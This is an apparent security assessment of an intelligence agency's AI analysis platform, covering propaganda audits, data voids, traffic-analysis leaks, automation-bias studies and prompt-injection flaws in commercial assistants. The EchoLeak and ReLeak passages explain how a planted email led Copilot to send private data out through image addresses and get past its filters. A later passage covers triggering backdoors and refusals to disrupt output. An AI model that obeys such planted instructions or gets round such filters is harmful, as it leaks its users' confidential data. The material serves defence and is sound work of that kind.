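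Audits in 2026 did not settle the matter. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian front that poses as a human rights group. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, as described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives by far the highest rate.

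| Audit | Models and answers | Questions | Counted here as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 15 false stories, each in a neutral, a leading and a manipulative wording | Repeats the claim, even with a caution attached | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 13 yes-or-no questions | Confirms a known false claim | 5% |
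| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 300 answers | 15 questions in 5 languages, a third of them neutral | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, from Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 50 claims in 3 languages | Endorses the claim, repeats it uncritically or treats it as part of a legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| NPR, August 2026 | 6 chatbots, 180 answers | 15 false stories, each in a neutral and a leading wording | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
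| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 256 answers | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even to contradict it | About 70% |

The definition of failure alone can change an audit's rate several times over. In GDI's audit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a claim in 70% of answers, but presented it as true in only 28% of those. If only answers that presented the claim as true counted as failures, which is close to the definition used by Alyukov and colleagues, its failure rate would be about 20% (0.70 × 0.28), and that of Mistral Large, a French model, about 34%. ISD did not measure falsehood, so its 18% would include an answer that accurately quoted the Russian foreign ministry and then refuted it.

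The wording of the questions also affects the results. In ISD's audit, Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a fixed opinion. NewsGuard's 33.55% combines three similar question styles, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked plainly whether something had happened. If NewsGuard's failure rate varied with wording in the same proportions as ISD's citation rate, chatbots would have failed on about 21% of its neutral questions. This estimate is rough because the two audits measured different things, but it suggests that wording explains less than half of the gap between 33.55% and 5%.

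The rest of the difference between the two audits has several possible causes. NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim cautiously as failures, tested some smaller chatbots and used mostly different stories. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, so nobody can rescore the answers. Their own sample is smaller than it looks, because they asked each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times. If the chatbots had failed one more question every time, the failure rate would have risen from 5% to nearly 13%.

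beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises NewsGuard's wider audits of news questions, in which the share of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same year, as the chatbots began to search the live web, refusals fell from 31% to zero. In 2024, about 26% of the answers the chatbots did give were false (18 out of 69), so accuracy worsened, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

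Few of the audits offer a baseline. NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search engines and found that chatbots were less likely to leave a falsehood entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. The models in an audit may also be out of date by the time the audit is published. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a model that had been available only to developers and that OpenAI had since retired.

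### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which few reliable sources exist. A search on such a topic may return only unreliable pages, and a chatbot that relies on the search will answer from those pages.

Alyukov and colleagues' strongest finding is that chatbots linked to the Pravda network only when answering narrow questions. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no links in 96 answers. Their ten narrow ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 34 links in 320 answers. They conclude that the links reflect voids in reliable coverage and not "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web to influence models. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of question, and that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas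 this one copies everything.

Their data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A void explains why a false page succeeds but not why someone wrote it. Even a campaign aimed at AI would do best where it had the least competition, so partly successful grooming would produce the same pattern. And a network that copies 18,000 posts a day will fill many obscure voids without choosing them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, though they doubt that this one does.

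*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) shows that deliberately planting content in chatbot answers takes little effort. The researchers found or created 56 data voids, which are search topics with little or no existing content, and published a single page in each. They then put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page turned up in 31% of answers, or 42.3% when the team used sites that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page carried a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made no large difference, perhaps because a doubtful user's search finds the same lone page. However, the questions contained terms that the researchers had planted, and an attacker would have to guess which terms people would use or get them to use the planted ones.

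### What this means for an intelligence platform

Alyukov and colleagues say ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this material, because it appears only in response to very specific questions on poorly covered topics. Intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions. One question GDI tested was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. In one of eight attempts, Mistral Large answered, "Yes, as of August 2026". In others, it found no evidence for the claim or attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a caution. An analyst who asked only once would not know that the answer varied by chance.

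Claude's answer about Volnoye would have served an analyst well. It attributed the claim to the ministry and said that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. GDI counts this answer as repeating the claim in its headline figure, but Russia's claims about what it has captured are useful intelligence. Public chatbots and analysts' tools therefore need different measures of failure.

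An agency can also rate sources for reliability and trace a report to its origin, defences that a member of the public lacks. Suppose an analyst gives the capture of a village a 10% chance, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the capture happened as if it did not. Five independent reports would raise the chance to 96%. Five Pravda sites copying one ministry statement count as one report and would raise it only to 25%. CheckFirst sells a feed that lists each of the network's articles with its source, so a platform could group the copies automatically. Like NewsGuard and GDI, CheckFirst has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check its count against the public sites.

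Blocking the network outright would achieve less. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), because other pages carried the same story. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, removing a bad source does not add reliable information, and the platform would do better to report that it has found no independent account.

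In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a large training collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 93% of those state media pages came from outlets under government editorial control, up from 39% in 2013. The latest increase came mostly because independent publishers had blocked web crawlers. When models retrieved a country's state media on territorial disputes, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all when the retrieved material was in English. An intelligence agency that collects only what is free to crawl may get the same slant, though it can pay for the newspapers that block crawlers.

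None of these audits tested an agency's system, and their rates do not transfer to one. The landing-ship platform might do much better than a public chatbot, or it might do worse if most of its questions fall into data voids. The service could find out by running its own audit on shipyards where recent images already show the truth. It would ask each question several times and in the local language, then count how often the platform repeats a planted claim as fact.

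## Tests and disclosed flaws that leak information or stop the system

An intruder may be able to learn what analysts are asking, or stop them getting answers, without breaking into the landing-ship platform. Researchers have inferred the topics of encrypted chats by watching network traffic. They have also made AI office assistants send out private data by emailing the assistants' users. These tests were on commercial systems, and there is no public evidence that a state-linked actor has used these flaws.

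### Inferring the topic of an encrypted chat

Encryption hides the words of a chat, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of each packet of data. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The usual web encryption adds a fixed amount to each packet, so longer pieces of text make larger packets:

size of encrypted packet = size of text + constant

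Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar patterns. An eavesdropper can train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise those patterns without decrypting anything.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 models. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question and put each version to every model 100 times. For comparison, they asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then tested their classifiers on 20 versions of the target question not used in training.

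The eavesdropper's classifier received a single score combining recall, the share of target chats it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and this one scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models leaked less, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models less still.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one chat in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, precision stayed at 100% when the eavesdropper caught between 5% and 20% of the target chats. For eight of those models, it stayed at 100% even when the eavesdropper caught half of them.

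### How many alarms would be false

Those perfect scores depend on a small sample. The published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,340 unrelated questions per model, a fifth of the total. In a sample that size, a single false alarm would cut the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%, the figure the paper gives for four models. The results for those four may therefore differ from the perfect ones by only one misjudged question. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

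Suppose an eavesdropper watches 10,000 chats, 10 of them on the target topic, and the classifier flags five of those 10. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags the other 9,990.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.13% | 5 | 13 | 72% |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 95% |

A classifier that raised no false alarms in 2,340 tries could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.13% (the usual 95% upper limit, roughly three divided by the number of tries). The published results therefore cannot rule out that most alarms would be false.

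An alarm is much more likely to be correct if the eavesdropper already knows whose connection to watch. Suppose all 10,000 chats come from an intelligence service's office and 500 of them are about the northern shipyard. With the same 50% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, the classifier would raise 250 correct alarms and about 12 false ones. Several alarms from the same person would be even stronger evidence.

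However, classification would also be harder. The study's classifier had to distinguish questions about money laundering from questions on subjects such as rainbows and coding courses. An intelligence service's other chats might be about other shipyards, and it is probably much harder to distinguish chats about the northern yard from chats about the southern one.

### Why the method suits a state, and how to block it

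Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), an article about the same research, gives a state actor at the internet provider level as one example of a well-placed eavesdropper. A government can order its own telephone and internet companies to copy traffic. It can also keep collecting traffic over a long period, and the classifiers improved as the researchers gave them more data. Watching traffic leaves no trace on the platform for a defender to find.

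The traffic still has to cross a network that the state controls or has broken into. The shipyard country could more easily watch an analyst using hotel Wi-Fi in its capital than one at headquarters. But states can sometimes break into foreign networks, as the compromise of US telecommunications companies showed. The state would also need access to the same model, or a similar one, to produce training examples.

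McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that reconstructed plausible sentences from an answer using the lengths of individual tokens. Another attack estimates the language of a translation from how long the answer takes. In a third, the attacker can work without observing network traffic, because some services save time by reusing work from earlier prompts. The attacker sends a test prompt to the same service, and a fast reply suggests that someone else recently asked something similar. An agency could prevent this by not sharing the stored work with other customers.

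The researchers began warning providers about Whisper Leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed piece of an answer. In a test on Microsoft's service, this lowered the classifier's combined score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8% for one OpenAI model that was especially hard to protect, and worked much better for most others. Adding dummy packets had a similar effect for that model but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

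These reductions could matter a lot when target chats are rare, even though they look small. In the main experiment, a model with a score of 93.4% gave the eavesdropper only 2.3% precision at 10% recall. This lends some support to Microsoft's judgement that its fix makes the attack impractical, though the company is assessing its own product. An agency with more to lose could turn off streaming, which would show the eavesdropper far less of the pattern but make the analyst wait for the complete answer.

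### Assistants that send out private data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails, chats and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The email contained instructions to the assistant, written to look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with genuine documents and then follow those instructions, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The model put private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent that data to the attacker when it automatically tried to load the image.

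Microsoft had a filter for hostile instructions, another that removed outside links, and a rule limiting where images could come from. The attack got past all three, avoiding the image rule by sending the request through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working commercial system, but the idea was not new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that, unlike EchoLeak, required a click. A researcher discovered it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security,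 had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

More flaws of this kind followed.

| Flaw | Product | What the user had to do | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research, connected to Gmail | Have the agent research the inbox | August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | June 2026 |
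| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | September and November 2026 |

SearchLeak used a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which ordinary filters were unlikely to flag, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported CoSnitch, another set of Copilot flaws, which also involved planting material in the assistant's lasting memory. Microsoft has fixed those flaws too.

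*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed the latest three attacks on 3 December. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where code runs, but the block failed. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers who found the attacks as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

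These flaws depend on an agent having access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identified. The landing-ship platform has all three, because its agent can read the service's notes, open foreign web pages and use tools that go online. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft. The platform needs the notes and the foreign pages, so the service would do best to restrict what the agent can send. ReLeak suggests that the service should enforce this restriction on the network rather than rely on the assistant's built-in filters.

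### Known flaws and known attacks

Researchers found all the flaws in the table and reported them to the companies. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* says nobody had observed a real attack using SearchLeak, and the researchers who found ReLeak knew of none using that flaw. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, but these scores measure how much harm the flaw could do, not whether attackers have used it.

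The lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring, because some would be hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in ShadowLeak the request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's servers, so the customer's monitoring might record nothing. In EchoLeak, the user might have noticed at most a broken image. The fix for EchoLeak came about four months after the flaw was discovered, and a state service that found the same flaw would have had no reason to report it.

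Criminals have already used the general method. In one case Anthropic reported, a thief stole keys from an AI vendor's testing system but was not after a government's secrets.

### What one flaw exposed at McKinsey

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, without deceiving a model. According to CodeWall, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 connections that other programs could use to communicate with the platform, and 22 of them required no login. One of those 22 saved users' searches and let the agent send its own commands to the database. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and McKinsey's scanners had not found the flaw.

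The two companies describe the consequences differently. CodeWall lists Lilli's files among the exposed material. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the agent had reached only a list of file names and that the files, stored elsewhere, were "never at risk". McKinsey said its own investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence of access to client data.

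Both accounts could be largely true, because CodeWall describes the data an intruder could have reached, while McKinsey describes the data it can tell someone read. A program can count millions of chat messages without opening them. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a personal commentary, finds the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully proven.

Even a list of file names from an intelligence platform could reveal what analysts had noticed and what they still wanted to know. A file called "northern yard, third hull, request for new images" would show the shipyard's home country that analysts had noticed the third hull and wanted more images of it. The stored chats would reveal more. CodeWall says Lilli's were in plain text, so anyone who reached the database could read them.

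The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any, but says an intruder could have removed the rules on what it may disclose or told it to include confidential information in its answers. A consultant might then copy that information into a document for someone outside the company.

An agency could limit the damage from an intrusion by keeping system prompts and stored chats apart. The running platform should be able to read the prompts but not change them. Older chats could go into a separate encrypted store, so that a brief intrusion exposes a month of questions instead of several years. The agency would also need to check its suppliers, since CodeWall reports that 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages passed through outside AI services.

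Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the security company SRLabs, looked into companies' AI assistants after the news about Lilli. They argue that the worst flaws are often in the systems around the model and have nothing to do with prompt injection. An agency that tests only how its model responds to hostile text could miss a connection that requires no login.

### Overloading a model or making it refuse

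An attacker can stop the platform without having a way to get data out. One possible way is to use up its computing power, because a short request can make a model write a very long answer. On the landing-ship platform, a planted web page could give the model a long puzzle or send an agent through an endless series of links.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the platform can produce 100,000 tokens a minute and a normal answer takes 1,000, so it can answer 100 questions a minute. If 4% of questions retrieve a planted page that stretches the answer to 20,000 tokens, the average answer rises to 1,760 tokens and the platform can answer only about 57 questions a minute. Limiting every answer to 3,000 tokens would raise capacity to about 93. The service would also need to limit how many pages an agent may open for each question.

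The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, which made models produce gibberish when they read a trigger phrase, also tested disruption. An article containing the trigger could spoil any answer that drew on the article, and the service might need time to work out which phrase was responsible.

An attacker could also use a model's safety rules to block its output. If a news article about the shipyard included text that looked like instructions for making a weapon, the platform might refuse to summarise anything retrieved with it. The software could then remove the suspicious article, try again and show the analyst what it had left out.

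TeamPCP has used hidden text against AI security scanners, which suggests this kind of attack is realistic. When Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, it goes to an older model, so hostile text might also push an agency's questions to a weaker model without stopping the service.

There is little public evidence that states have done any of this to AI systems. A CIA official described the November 2026 incident as a disruption but did not say whether the hackers intended it. The agencies could equally have caused the outage by disconnecting the system to investigate. A state that could disable an agency's AI would have good reason to wait for a crisis, so the lack of known cases in quieter times is weak evidence that no state has prepared to do so.

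### Which protections hold on a closed network

A closed network makes traffic analysis much harder, because an outsider might see only an encrypted line carrying many people's work at once. The agency also controls both ends of that line, so it can send packets of equal size at a constant rate. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection that reduces speed and uses more bandwidth. That may be impractical for a public chatbot with millions of users but feasible for a few thousand analysts. Someone with a device inside the network could still watch individual computers' traffic, so random padding would still be useful there.

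Isolation also blocks the direct route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used to send data out. A hidden instruction could still make the model put a secret in a draft, which an analyst might then send to an allied government or move to a less protected network. To prevent this, the platform could give each draft the highest classification of any document the model retrieved for it, and require someone to review the draft before lowering its classification.

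Fixes may take longer to reach closed networks. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without its customers having to do anything, but the operators of a closed network with its own copy of an assistant would have to wait for the supplier to deliver an update and then test it themselves. Until then, they would rely on the network's isolation to contain a flaw already fixed elsewhere.

The ordinary precautions missing from Lilli also matter on a closed network. Isolation keeps outsiders from reaching a connection that requires no login, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside. Limits on answer length and the number of steps an agent can take work as well on a closed network as on the internet. They may matter more there, because an agency that owns all its computers cannot quickly rent extra capacity when the platform slows down.

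## Studies of how people handle wrong machine analysis

A false answer about the northern shipyard does little harm if the analyst opens a satellite image and sees the new hull. The earlier estimate for planted documents used an invented 30% chance that the analyst would believe the answer. Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, though mostly on tasks much simpler than writing an intelligence assessment.

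Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on wrong advice, for example by reporting a ship that does not exist. In an error of omission, the analyst misses something, such as a new ship, because the machine did not report it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when the machine has a good record.

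### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

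How much people relied on AI depended on their knowledge and experience of it. Those with the least changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know more learn its limits.

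These rates measure automation bias imperfectly because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Few participants also scored near the top of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1. About three-quarters scored below 0.31, and only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and analyzed responses to right and wrong advice separately. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI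 was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, they would have played about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

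Participants in both experiments had to answer before they saw the advice. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that answering first reduces over-reliance. An analyst on the landing-ship platform would normally see the AI's answer first and might accept wrong answers more often than the cadets did.

### Security analysts and planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw verdicts and reasons from Microsoft's AI agent, and 52 worked without it. The rest saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible reasons. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80% of the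 agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" ones were right. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

| Agent's verdict | Wrong answers from analysts who saw it | Wrong answers from analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, incorrect | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, incorrect | 46% | 17% |

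The agent's false alarms made little difference, and the six-point gap could be due to chance. Its false all-clears had a much larger effect, raising the share of analysts who missed a malicious email from 17% to 46%. This is worrying for the landing-ship platform, because "repairs only" is also an all-clear.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and supports the product's practice of closing those cases automatically. This may be sensible when the agent's mistakes are accidental, but it is riskier when an attacker can cause them. Analysts who saw the agent's false all-clears still caught 54% of them, and automatic closure would remove that check. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

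Other security analysts found many errors when they had the evidence and were looking for faults. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, recruited 18 analysts at Google and used 50 real incidents. In one experiment, 15 of the analysts read the investigation records and compared a colleague's summary with one by Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. They found factual errors in Gemini's summary in 42% of 211 comparisons, and missing details in 35%.

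Analysts then edited some of the machine's drafts. Two colleagues who had not taken part preferred the edited drafts in 77% of comparisons and the original human summaries in 11%. However, a reviewer may prefer a draft that still contains an error. The model's errors were also accidental, whereas an attacker could choose an error that fits the rest of the file.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study of daily work, covering 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts made to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly used the models to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because Bono's analysts also made every final decision.

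### Citations, confidence and explanations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 members of the public put their own questions to ChatGPT. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were random links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with valid citations most. Five citations were no more convincing than one. Participants checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them.

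Intelligence analysts would probably check citations more often, since they have to justify their sources. But checking helps less when the document store has been poisoned. A random link is easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas a planted article about the shipyard would support the false answer.

Statements about an adviser's reliability also affect trust. In the nine-country experiment, calling the AI thoroughly tested made people slightly more likely to change their answers. The cadets reacted more strongly, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested than when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, but the experiment set the description independently of whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict accuracy. A real platform's test results could be equally misleading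 if an intruder corrupted the platform after the tests. Neither experiment tested confidence levels attached to individual judgements, such as "high confidence" in an intelligence report.

Explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of the answers a user judges correct that are wrong. Participants accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and many of those they accepted were wrong. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer.

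### Time pressure

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, used a task much closer to intelligence work. They gave 30 participants from a German master's programme in intelligence and security studies half an hour to assess a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. Some had AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places, while the others had ordinary keyword search. The AI group produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to experts' estimates. This helps explain why a hurried analyst would rely on such a tool, but the researchers did not test a corrupted one. They also warn that AI has limits when the evidence is ambiguous or contradictory.

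People are less likely to catch errors when they are rushed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An intruder who waited until the week the landing ships sailed would therefore reach analysts when they had the least time to check the AI's work.

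### What tradecraft adds

Analytic tradecraft is the methods that intelligence analysts use to judge evidence and reach conclusions. One method is to rate sources. A common NATO scale uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the report. A little-known port newspaper would get a cautious rating, even if the platform repeated its claims in confident language.

Analysts can also test rival hypotheses by comparing each piece of evidence with each explanation. Steel deliveries to the northern yard fit both repairs and new construction, so they do little to show which is happening. An order for four complete sets of ship's engines fits construction much better. If the only evidence against construction is a group of similar articles, the analyst has good reason to check where they came from. In peer review, a colleague then looks for weak points in the draft,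 but this helps less if the colleague checks the draft by asking the same platform.

Evidence for these methods is mixed even without AI. According to a summary of RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two controlled experiments in 2000. A 2004 study found that comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without a professional intelligence background.

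There is little public evidence on how well tradecraft catches errors in machine-written drafts. McMahon (2024) examines whether AI can meet US analytic standards, such as separating evidence from judgement and considering alternatives. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* covers how to verify that a model's summaries meet them. Both concern the quality of the machine's work, not whether analysts notice its mistakes. The for-and-against explanations are the closest test of weighing rival hypotheses, and the Google experiment is the closest test of peer review. An agency could get better evidence by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many remain after each stage of review.

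### When analysts distrust a sound system

The shipyard country could also gain by making analysts distrust a platform that works. Its intelligence service could spread a false rumour that it has poisoned the document store. The agency would struggle to disprove the rumour, because any ordinary mistake by the model could look like sabotage. A real breach could have the same effect, even if the hackers only copied files.

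Bono's experiment gives a rough idea of what analysts lose when they stop using a sound tool. Analysts without the agent wrongly called harmless emails malicious 35% of the time, compared with 14% for analysts who saw a correct verdict.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, found that analysts can be too suspicious of genuine material. They showed 32 US government intelligence analysts real photographs and AI-generated images. Before training, the analysts judged 72% of the images correctly, but mistook about a third of the real photographs for AI-generated images.

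About half of the test images were real photographs, but the share would probably be much higher in an analyst's normal work. If 50 of 1,000 images were fake and the analysts' error rates stayed the same, they would flag 39 fakes and about 310 real photographs as fake. Half an hour of training raised their accuracy on real photographs by 14 percentage points, which would cut those false alarms to about 180. But the improvement could plausibly have been anywhere from less than one point to nearly 28, and the researchers tested the analysts immediately after the training, so the effect may not last.

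Soldiers can also be wary of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), a co-author's account of the research, they were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The experiments show a preference about the source of advice but provide little evidence of how well participants would spot a false recommendation. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

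Rejecting correct information can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### From volunteers to trained analysts

Results from students and the public may not carry over to trained analysts, and it is hard to predict whether analysts would do better or worse. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the analysts in Kamali and colleagues' study judged images no better than members of the public, who had scored about 75% on a larger set of similar images. In the 2004 study, comparing hypotheses helped only the people without intelligence experience.

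The experimental tasks also differ from intelligence work. Participants could check the easier aircraft against a guide on the screen, while an intelligence analyst may have no way to confirm what is happening inside a shipyard. Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, but a real attack might come after months of accurate answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, so an intruder has another reason to wait.

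The choice of study can reverse the earlier comparison of attacks on the landing-ship platform. Both estimates here use *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate for the technical steps. If the chance that the analyst believes the answer is the cadets' 8.3%, planted documents would have a 3% chance of changing the minister's decision and an expected gain of 1 point. If it is the 46% from Bono's false all-clears, the chance of changing the decision would be about 17% and the gain 14.6 points, more than the 10 for breaching the platform. The cadets could check the advice for themselves, so their figure probably fits an analyst with a recent satellite image better than one who has only the platform's summary and cannot check it.
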